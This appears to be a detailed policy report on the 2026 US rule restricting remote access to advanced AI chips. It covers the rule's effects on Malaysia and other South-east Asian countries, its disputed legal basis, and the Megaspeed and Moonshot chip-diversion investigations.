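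BIS reviews these applications case by case. According to the National Law Review, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's export controls, and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. An application from a university in São Paulo therefore depends partly on Brazil's record of export enforcement, which the university cannot improve.

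The main exemption from the five-country licence requirement applies when the final recipient or user of the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Suppliers that use the exemption must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional users, and the product, quantity, date and TPP.

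| Transaction in one of the five countries | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A local telecom company buys H100s for its own data centre | Yes |
| A public university buys H100s for its laboratory | Yes |
| A European cloud company installs H100s | Yes |
| An American cloud company installs H100s | No, if the supplier reports monthly |
| A local university rents compute from that American company | No |
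| The American company's data centre supplies over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes, under the worldwide limit |

Whether a local researcher needs a US licence to use a chip thus depends on who owns it. Renting may be enough for a university that only needs to run experiments, but it does not meet the needs of a government that wants domestic ownership. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local, European and Asian competitors, which have to wait for a decision before they can install the same hardware.

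In the five countries, the new rule therefore favours the arrangement Harithas expected under the Diffusion Rule, in which local firms lease their data halls to American cloud companies. But the rule sets no national quota, so BIS could in principle approve every application from a local buyer. How much the licence requirement harms these countries will depend on how quickly and how often BIS grants licences.

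The same countries also face new limits on designing their own chips. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips, and BIS has removed two ways to rebut that presumption for designers based in the five countries. According to the National Law Review, designers there will generally need BIS approval before a foundry can treat their chips as uncontrolled. BIS wants to stop Chinese designers from using foreign foundries, but the requirement also applies to Brazilian or Malaysian start-ups with no Chinese connection.

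### Easier terms for the UAE

The UAE, a high-income hub with large data-centre projects, gets better terms than any of the five. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain a wide range of sensitive technology, including AI chips, without a licence. The Remote Access Rule preserves this treatment. According to Legal 500, most transfers of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, but officials review applications with a presumption of approval. Transfers need no licence if the final recipient and all users are on a BIS list of approved entities.

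A company in Abu Dhabi that is not on the list therefore starts from a presumption of approval, while one in Jakarta starts with no presumption either way. The worldwide limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to the UAE. The UAE's terms show that Washington will allow large foreign-owned clusters when it has a separate understanding with the host government. The understanding with the UAE reportedly included matching investment in the United States.

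### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

Governments can lose access because of what companies on their territory do. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved may face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List.

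Import restrictions would be unusual here because they could hurt exporters with no connection to AI. Thai food producers, for instance, might lose sales because a data centre failed to check its customers. BIS has promised only to "consider" such measures, so none is automatic. The threat could still persuade a government to supervise its data centres more closely than its own law requires. Governments must also guess how much supervision Washington will accept as enough.

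### The dispute over legal authority

For years BIS told companies that its rules did not cover renting out compute. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that export controls cover goods, software and technology, and that a provider of computing capacity sends the user none of these. The customer sends data and receives results, while the chip stays where it is.

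BIS now bases its authority on the hardware. It requires a licence to ship chips to a certain kind of data centre, much as it has long restricted goods bound for weapons programmes. If a chip is already abroad, BIS treats a change in the data centre's customers as a transfer of the chip. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old position considerably but does not abandon it.

In WilmerHale's view, BIS appears to be regulating a service that non-Americans provide to other non-Americans, and it is unclear whether its governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the statute to cloud access. Critics can ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

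That is awkward for BIS but not conclusive, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have. BIS's authority looks strongest where it sets conditions on future chip sales, and weakest where an operator lawfully imported its chips years ago, signed a contract with a Chinese customer in reliance on the old guidance, and now needs permission to keep serving that customer.

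An October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" based in China. BIS says this phrase always covered exports to third countries on behalf of a Chinese company, for example when the company bought the chips or rented more than half of a data centre's total compute. It advises anyone who broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. The National Law Review is openly sarcastic about BIS's claim because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented compute, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements on past deployments contestable.

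The two tests can give opposite results. If a data centre with 600 H100s rents 400 to a Chinese company, it supplies only 6.3 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but the customer has two-thirds of the compute and so triggers the older control as BIS reads it. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to the same company passes the 50% test but exceeds the new limit, at 15.8 million TPP. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator could follow that instruction and still need a licence under the new limit.

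### Remaining loopholes

The rule does not, by its terms, limit how much compute a Chinese company can rent in the United States. The National Law Review notes that BIS controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and that a chip installed in an American data centre has gone through none of these. American authorities can monitor such a data centre more easily than one abroad, but a developing economy that loses Chinese customers could fairly complain if those customers moved to American sites.

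A Chinese firm may also be able to stay under the threshold by renting from several unrelated providers. BIS adds up compute across linked data centres, but those of two companies that share no resources or workloads do not seem to count as linked. The firm might rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers, about 111 million TPP in all, without putting any of them over the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because training needs fast connections between the chips, but it could run finished models quite easily, since each site can handle users' requests separately.

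Chinese companies may also be able to buy some chips directly, under the case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026. A Chinese company could win approval to install chips in China while a data centre in Indonesia waits for permission to rent similar chips to it. This weakens the argument that renting is uniquely dangerous, though licences for direct sales also carry conditions.

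### China's response and the first weeks

China objected at once. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it disrupted global supply chains, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. He accused Washington of interfering in China's trade and technological cooperation with other countries. VOA also quotes him as saying that the United States had broken understandings between the two governments and that China would take "necessary measures", which he did not specify in these reports.

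The timing made the dispute more delicate, because BIS released the rule as President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year during a fragile trade truce. The rule also followed a public argument between the Treasury and Commerce over alleged chip diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed action in that case to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, enforcement of the new rule may depend on relations with Beijing as well as on the evidence against a particular data centre.

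On 1 December, Holland & Knight still described the rule in its original form. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster have suggested that their clients comment on the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, and Legal 500 have suggested asking BIS how it will judge applications from data centres. Operators with Chinese customers cannot wait for the answers, because their 90 days run out only four weeks after the comment period closes.

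## Malaysia: a data-centre industry built on imported chips

Malaysia's data-centre industry depends heavily on imported chips that another government licenses. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that the Malaysian government approved data-centre projects worth 1.25 billion ringgit (RM) in 2021, 0.4% of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion, or 44%. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia tightens scrutiny of data centres* (2026) cites official figures that put the total since 2021 at RM385.7 billion, about US$96 billion.

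These totals record what investors told officials they planned to spend. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that only 55 of 117 approved projects were operating in November 2026. Earlier totals are also hard to compare. The ministry of investment and trade counted 12 projects worth RM90.2 billion up to June 2024, according to The Sun's *MIDA approves 12 data centre projects worth RM90.2b*. Bernama reported that the official count a year later was 143 projects worth RM144.4 billion, so officials had probably changed what they included.

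Most of the growth has been in Johor, the state that borders Singapore. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, a regional body that monitors East Asian economies, reports that Johor had almost no data centres in 2020 and about 80% of the country's operating capacity by 2024. Singapore banned new large data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built across the border instead, close to Singapore's undersea cables and engineers. Malaysia also offered cheap electricity, plenty of water and neutral ground for American and Chinese companies. The government never had a full policy for the industry, according to *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom*, a study from the Singapore research institute ISEAS. Officials secured the big investments through improvised measures.

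### How much capacity is real

AMRO puts Malaysia's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 0.86 to 1 gigawatt and expects 3 to 4 gigawatts by 2029. The 117 approved projects could together draw far more, up to 23.5 gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). That is 87% of the generating capacity AMRO gives for Peninsular Malaysia.

The government does not seem to expect that. It forecasts that data centres will take 11% of a national electricity demand of 22.5 gigawatts in 2027 and 21% of 49.8 gigawatts in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. That is about 2.5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10.5 gigawatts in 2050.

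The gap arises partly because operators reserve more electricity than they use. In September 2025 the national utility supplied 29 data centres with a combined maximum demand of 3.8 gigawatts, according to figures in TechNode Global, roughly four times the capacity AMRO counted three months later. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators may have signed large contracts to lock in the price of power, with half the capacity meant for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia might never be built. Some projects that investors now cancel because of the US rule might have failed anyway.

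### Who the customers are

Nobody has a reliable figure for Chinese demand. Industry insiders estimate that about half of Malaysia's capacity, which they put at 1.4 gigawatts, serves the Chinese market. Other industry and government sources say ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. If Johor still has 80% of the national total, ByteDance would lease about 72% of Malaysia's capacity, so the two estimates conflict unless they measure different things.

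The trade ministry cannot settle the question. Its minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told a newspaper in November that data-centre operators had not yet given it details of their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysian law had never required operators to do so. Many are colocation companies whose tenants install their own servers, so they may not know who ultimately uses the compute.

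A large Chinese share would not necessarily mean large exposure to the US rule. At DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company with sites in Johor, TikTok accounts for less than 40% of the 2.3 gigawatts of bookings, according to a source familiar with the firm, and uses that space for ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Some of ByteDance's other work might also qualify for the rule's exception for recommender systems.

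American companies were already expanding before the rule. In 2025 the government approved about RM58 billion of investment from each of Singapore and China, and RM15.1 billion from the United States (Tan, 2026, *Johor leads as Malaysia’s approved investments hit record RM426.7 billion in 2025*). In the first nine months of 2026, approved American investment rose to about RM60 billion, compared with around RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. These numbers cover every industry, but cloud companies are prominent among the American investors. Google plans to spend US$15 billion in Malaysia over two years.

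The government's own choices have made the industry more dependent on controlled chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that officials had been turning away data centres unrelated to AI for about two years, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*. The policy saves electricity and water for projects that officials consider more valuable. But advanced AI centres mostly need chips that require an American licence, while centres for email and online shopping can run without them.

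### Jobs, suppliers and tax

Data centres create very few jobs for the money invested. The table shows approved investment per expected job, calculated from Bernama's figures, a parliamentary reply reported in *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026), and the manufacturing figures in Malay Mail's *Malaysia’s 1Q 2026 approved investments hit RM92.8b as domestic inflows strengthen* (2026).

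| Projects | Approved investment | Expected jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 data-centre projects, 2021 to June 2025 | RM144.4 billion | 1,429 | RM101 million |
| 27 data-centre projects approved by a government task force, to July 2026 | RM226.0 billion | 4,053 | RM56 million |
| 501 manufacturing projects, first quarter of 2026 | RM24.1 billion | 30,468 | RM0.8 million |

Even on the more generous count, a job in a data centre takes about 70 times as much investment as one in a factory. That count may be too high, because it implies 150 jobs per project, while AMRO finds that most data centres employ 30 to 50 permanent staff. These 27 projects are, however, unusually large. The ministry responsible for digital policy says that 3,523 of the 4,053 jobs will be highly skilled and expects Malaysians to fill 89% of those. AMRO is less confident about recruitment, because Malaysia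 lacks suitable graduates and loses many skilled workers to Singapore.

Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, who chairs the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, thinks such comparisons miss the point. In *Data centres generate wider indirect economic spillover benefits* (The Star, 2026), he compares data centres to a motorway, which nobody would judge by its number of toll collectors. The analogy holds to the extent that Malaysian businesses use the data centres. If foreign companies rent most of the compute to serve users elsewhere, Malaysia benefits mainly from what they pay local suppliers and the state.

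AMRO estimates that about 30% of the value added from capital spending on data centres stays in Malaysia, mostly through construction, because operators import nearly all the equipment. The share rises to about 70% for running costs, mainly leases and utilities. Construction companies won a record RM18.2 billion of data-centre contracts in 2026. Data centres exported RM10.7 billion of services between January and September 2025, according to the central bank governor in The Star's *Bank Negara cautiously optimistic on FDI inflow into Malaysian in 2026* (2025).

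The government now requires at least 30% local content in projects its task force approves, and it checks compliance every six months. AMRO had already estimated the local share of capital spending at about 30%, so the rule may mostly preserve what local firms had, although the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

Tax is the weakest part of the government's case. AMRO describes a scheme that lets a new operator choose between a special income-tax rate of 10 or 15% and an allowance worth 60 or 100% of its capital spending. For a company that has just bought billions of ringgit of servers, the allowance could cancel out taxable profits for years. TechNode's *大马25年获批投资出炉* (2026) reports that officials have since revised the scheme to take account of power and water efficiency, local suppliers, high-value jobs and links with universities. Links' *Malaysia's data centre boom*, an article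 by an official of the small Socialist Party, asks how much tax operators pay, net of incentives and the cost of infrastructure. Without an answer, nobody can say whether the industry is a net gain for the treasury.

### Electricity and water

By December 2024 data centres had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts of power, about 40% of the peninsula's generating capacity. Johor turned down around 30% of the applications it received between June and October that year, mostly because operators could not show that they would use resources sustainably. AMRO estimates that 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needs about 4.2 million litres of water a day for cooling. Residents near sites in Johor have complained of dust and held a public protest. Officials put a project in Selangor on hold after a dispute with neighbours.

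These limits were delaying projects before Washington acted. In late October 2026 Johari told parliament that he had not answered 24 new applications because the government first had to check whether there was enough power (Malaysiakini, *24数据中心申请暂未拍板，政府将先确保电水充足*, 2026). Officials also plan a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, to protect households and factories.

Malaysia therefore gets construction work, rent, electricity sales and some export income from data centres, but gives up scarce power and an unknown amount of tax revenue. It has a reason to keep the industry, but less reason to accept every project regardless of its terms.

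### From chip permits to a disclosure law

American pressure began well before the Remote Access Rule. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul, then trade minister, said Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips, so that servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". He promised tighter rules but warned that enforcement was harder than it sounded (Malay Mail, *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny*, 2025).

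On 14 July 2025 the ministry issued a directive on US-origin AI chips leaving or passing through the country. The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025) describes it as a way to close regulatory gaps while officials considered whether to add the chips to Malaysia's permanent list of strategic goods. Exporters who know or suspect that a chip will be put to a restricted use must notify the ministry 30 days in advance, and the ministry can then require a permit.

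The directive is narrower than the announcement suggested. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the law behind it concerns weapons of mass destruction. A company shipping chips to a Chinese internet firm for ordinary commercial use may therefore fall outside it. Exporters of chips that need a permit must attach a re-export licence from the country of origin, so Malaysia waits for a US decision on American chips before making its own.

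Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and the directive did not restrict renting them to foreign customers. The Malaysian investment bank MIDF expected "zero impact" on domestic data centres, according to The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*, and hoped the measure would placate the US government. The directive had little effect on the industry because it did not restrict the industry's main business with Chinese customers.

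Malaysia and the United States signed a trade agreement on 26 October 2025. The US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, says the two countries committed to cooperate on export controls. But Malaysia would not have to align with US economic-security measures until the agreement entered into force, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *The US–Malaysia Agreement*.

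In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreement was meant to soften. A few weeks later Johari called the agreement "null and void" (Malay Mail, *Johari*, 2026), but The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) found its legal status less clear. By July Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before the government decided on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). The agreement is therefore a weak legal basis for Malaysia's help with chip controls.

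On 12 November 2026, after the allegations about Megaspeed but before the US rule, Johari announced a law that would require data centres to report who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. He later limited the chip-reporting requirement to chips under US export controls. A separate bill on data-centre infrastructure should reach parliament in 2027.

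Johari's statements the same week showed how little the ministry knew. He first said that tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). Six days later, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reported him as saying he had seen no documents proving that tenants had traded the chips. A register of imported chips would at least give inspectors something to compare with customs records.

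The law would also help Malaysia with its own electricity problem. Johari wants operators to pay for the power they reserve even if they don't use it, so he needs to know how much each has reserved.

On 18 November, two days after Washington announced the Remote Access Rule, Johari told operators, "If you are not prepared to comply, then you should not operate in Malaysia." CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the ministry will inform all 117 projects of the requirements once Washington has officially communicated them. The US deadline for operators with Chinese customers will probably pass before any Malaysian law specifies what records they must keep.

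### Effects of the rule so far

The clearest market losses came before the rule. YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data-centre business partners with Nvidia, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November as investors tried to gauge its exposure to Megaspeed. That week, bankers working on financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia told The Straits Times that they estimated about half of all such deals had stalled.

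DayOne and the Australian company Firmus have since suspended plans to list their shares, and AirTrunk, which has more than 420 megawatts in Malaysia, has postponed a US$1.5 billion fundraising in Singapore. A banker in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had put new deals on hold and expected three to six months of uncertainty. The effects of the rule and the scandal on these decisions are hard to separate. No output figures cover the period since the rule took effect. The economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter, before either shock.

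Forecasts differ, mostly depending on which businesses the forecaster is considering. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. The effect looks small for such a large industry because imported servers add little to national output, so delaying them does little to reduce it.

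Analysts at Kenanga and RHB, two other Malaysian banks, expect only a limited effect on builders because most of the builders' clients are American cloud companies, which can import chips without a licence. RHB expects chip orders for projects under way to remain largely intact for six to twelve months. Johor's investment minister, Lee Ting Han, expects delays but no widespread cancellations.

Malaysian owners could still lose out even if all these forecasts are right, because American companies could replace local and Chinese-linked operators. Growth figures would hardly show this, but it would be a serious setback for a government that wants Malaysian firms to own AI infrastructure.

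### Why Malaysia enforces an American rule

Johari's explanation is that companies that want American chips must follow American rules. Malaysia designs no substitute for these chips, and an operator that loses its supply is left with an expensive, empty building. Lenders reinforce the rules without any action by the government, since a company under US investigation may be unable to get a bank loan.

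Malaysia also has much more to lose in goods trade with the United States than in data centres. It exported goods worth about RM233 billion there in 2025, over sixteen times the annual rate of its data-centre service exports. Yusof (2026), in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, reports that Malaysia's relatively low tariff depended on promised reforms against forced labour, while a separate US investigation could lead to higher levies. BIS has now also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The Malaysian government would therefore probably cooperate even if it thought the chip rule unfair.

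Tariffs cannot fully explain Malaysia's permit requirement, because the country kept it after the Supreme Court ruling, when its trade minister considered the trade agreement dead. Access to chips and the wish to look like a safe place to invest seem to have been reason enough to keep a measure with so few drawbacks.

The new rule requires more, and Malaysia could stop cooperating if it no longer benefits. This would be most likely to happen if Washington refused or left unanswered a long series of licence applications from companies that had met all its demands. Good alternative chips from China would have a similar effect, and Malaysia's disclosure law, as Johari describes it, would let operators install them without declaring them. China could also penalise compliance by withholding investment or minerals. None of this has happened yet. Malaysia might also formally comply while checking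 very little, which would be harder for Washington to detect than open refusal.

Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, proposes that Malaysia give the ministry stronger oversight powers, build domestic demand for AI data centres and negotiate with Washington together with its neighbours. A joint position would be hard to reach because the countries on the American list are in quite different situations.

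### Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore

Indonesia has the fewest legal tools for controlling chip exports. Maria Monica Wihardja, an economist at ISEAS, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the country has no dedicated export-control regime and relies on scattered customs and trade laws. A buyer might therefore re-export an imported chip without clear legal consequences. Indonesia would need new legislation to do what Malaysia did with a directive. It does not seem to have announced any or responded publicly to the rule. The issue may be less urgent there because, according to AMRO, slow approvals and delayed tax exemptions had already discouraged some data-centre investors.

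Wihardja says Thailand has an export-control law but has not fully implemented it. The Business Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* reports that the country had 42 data centres as of February 2026, with 3,400 megawatts of computing load and about US$22.6 billion of investment. TikTok invested another US$24.6 billion during the year, so Thailand may depend heavily on one Chinese-owned customer, although the US rule will affect only the part that uses advanced chips. In October a government committee announced minimum standards for land use, fuel storage, water and the environment, but did not mention chips or customers. Unlike Malaysia, Thailand has not publicly promised to enforce the US rule.

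Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, says that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese firms in the past two years passed through South-east Asia. Brazil also attracts large data-centre investments, but those cases do not explain why BIS considers it a comparable risk. Its government does not appear to have responded formally. Brazil is a large country outside the region, so it has little reason to join a common South-east Asian position and would probably have to make its case to Washington alone.

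Singapore is a high-income hub with an established export-control system and about 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. It earns money as a base for companies that buy, finance and resell hardware across the region, so its reputation matters more to it than the number of chips it hosts. Within a day of the US announcement, its ministries said they had begun talks with Washington about trusted access for Singapore companies, while Malaysia was still asking what the rule required.

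## Megaspeed and Kimi K3: enforcing limits across borders

Singapore's best-known chip case concerns Megaspeed, a local cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres. US officials have investigated it since 2024 on suspicion of diverting restricted chips to China. In July 2026 the White House made a related accusation against Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, about the chips used for its model Kimi K3. Nobody has publicly proved either accusation. Both cases involve exporting chips and renting them out. Until November 2026, US law prohibited sending a top-end AI chip to China without a licence, but usually allowed renting the same chip to a Chinese company in a third country.

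### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its assets rose from US$33 million that year to US$3 billion in 2024, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, which compiles Reuters reports. Thairath, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least US$4.6 billion, by November 2025. Bloomberg took these figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data.

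Bloomberg also found a gap between these imports and the data-centre capacity Megaspeed had declared, according to Tom's Hardware. The gap is the main public reason to suspect that chips left the region. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 136,000 chips need about 190 megawatts, and newer chips need more, so a shortfall that large should be visible. A shortfall would not prove diversion, because a company growing this fast might store servers until a building is ready. Nvidia has said it found no evidence that chips were diverted.

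In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's data centres appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The article called this "not necessarily illegal", though it could be unlawful if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. Most of the chips in the records the Times examined came from the American branch of a Chinese firm that the US government had already sanctioned for supplying China's military.

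The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a timeline of the investigation that the US Commerce and Justice departments published in mid-November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

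On 23 November 2026 Commerce moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. In the official notice, Commerce cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion but does not claim that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and promises to use all legal means to protect its reputation.

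Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips and assess its compliance. However, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that the company has not disclosed how many chips it owns or what US inspectors examined.

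Singapore police have been investigating several companies since February 2025 for possible false declarations about where servers were going. The companies bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police want to know whether the servers then went elsewhere. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed chief executive, had committed offences related to the declarations, but gave her a stern warning for understating her role in the company, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. US officials suspect Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports the US attorney general's statement that investigators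 have not reached a conclusion.

Malaysia has established even less. Its trade ministry is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported any of the chips it imported. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the chips had left the country. The public record therefore shows that Megaspeed bought a huge number of chips and rented some to Chinese customers, but not that any reached China.

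### The White House claim about Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed in a social-media post that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed" such chips in Thailand, "likely" for training (Stan, 2026, *White House*). He called this a breach of US export rules. He also accused Moonshot of distilling an American model, which means training its own model on the other's outputs. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

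The quoted statement does not identify a data centre, an operator or the number of chips, and the word "likely" shows that the link to training is an inference. In November, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, repeated the claim more firmly. He told Hindustan Times that Thailand had hosted the servers Moonshot "used to train its Kimi K3 model", and gave the White House as his source.

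The technology publication The Information later reported that Moonshot had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Engineers improved the network between the separate data centres so that the chips could train one model. If this is correct, Thailand was at most one of several sources.

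In November Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, probably far too few to train a model of K3's size in a practical time. It would still matter legally because the chips would be in China, where the United States does not allow exporters to send them.

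Kratsios's terms "acquired" and "accessed" therefore describe different legal situations. A Chinese company that bought GB300 servers for itself, even for use in Thailand, would have needed a licence as BIS reads its October 2023 rule. A company that rented a minority of a Thai operator's chips would probably have broken no US rule before 19 November 2026. Bloomberg's customs figures for Megaspeed also do not show whether the chips were illegally moved or legally rented. Chips missing from Malaysia would suggest illegal re-export, whereas chips that Alibaba rented in Malaysia would suggest a business that Washington knew about and tolerated.

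Shortly before the new rule, Moonshot was in talks to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, mainly to run models, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If these were B200s, they would amount to 288 million TPP, 24 times the threshold BIS then introduced. Stricter terms in Malaysia or Thailand alone would have left the European option open. Economists call it leakage when limits in some places push an activity to places without them.

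### What each government can see

Transactions like those under investigation in Singapore leave records in at least three countries. The American server maker knows what it sold and to whom. Singapore has the buyer's company filings and its declarations about the destination. Malaysia has the import records and can inspect the building where the servers were supposed to go. If the servers then moved on, the proof is in a fourth country, possibly China, which has no reason to help.

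In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs and law minister, K Shanmugam, announced fraud charges against three men over servers shipped to Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, adding that no single country could deal with an international chain of events by itself (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

Singapore's legal position makes enforcement harder. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) explains that Singapore enforces only its own laws. Its police must show that somebody lied to a supplier or to Singapore's authorities, not that US export controls were breached. But to show that a declared destination was false, they need to know the real one, and the evidence for that is abroad.

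Singapore's police have had trouble getting information even from the United States, which wrote the rule. They sought information about Supermicro, an American server supplier, and say that the company provided "limited cooperation". They raised this with US authorities and have repeated their request several times since September 2025, with little result. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore had asked for information and "not all of it was forthcoming". He said this in the same month that Washington threatened countries that tolerate evasion. US prosecutors may have good reasons to protect evidence in a criminal case, but host states need to see that evidence before they can act on it.

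A prosecution can also fail because of when the chips were shipped. Malaysia has required permits for re-exports only since July 2025, and its trade ministry says it has never issued one to Speedmatrix, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. A shipment without a permit after that date could be an offence. If the chips left in 2024, Malaysia would probably have to prove a false customs declaration instead, even if the same shipment broke US law.

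### Ownership and control

US rules depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so enforcers have to identify that parent. Swiftdata, a Singapore company registered in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed. The two share an office address, and their filings list the same two people as their only officers. Someone who checked only Megaspeed's immediate owner would find another Singapore company.

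The research group C4ADS (2026) traced the ownership further and concluded that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Its specialists reached only this cautious conclusion even with corporate records and time to study them, and a data-centre manager in Jakarta with an order to fill will usually know less about a company's owners.

Company filings can also fail to show who runs a business. Megaspeed's filings list Huang as managing director only from March to November 2023. Yet US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left two months later. Anyone checking customers against the register would have missed her for most of that time.

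### Why a host state may not look

Server inspectors need to be able to identify a chip inside a sealed machine, compare serial numbers and read a hosting contract. Many developing economies have few people with these skills, and a customs service that depends on import duties has more urgent work for them. In Malaysia, imports needed no permit, so officers had little reason to record where each AI chip went.

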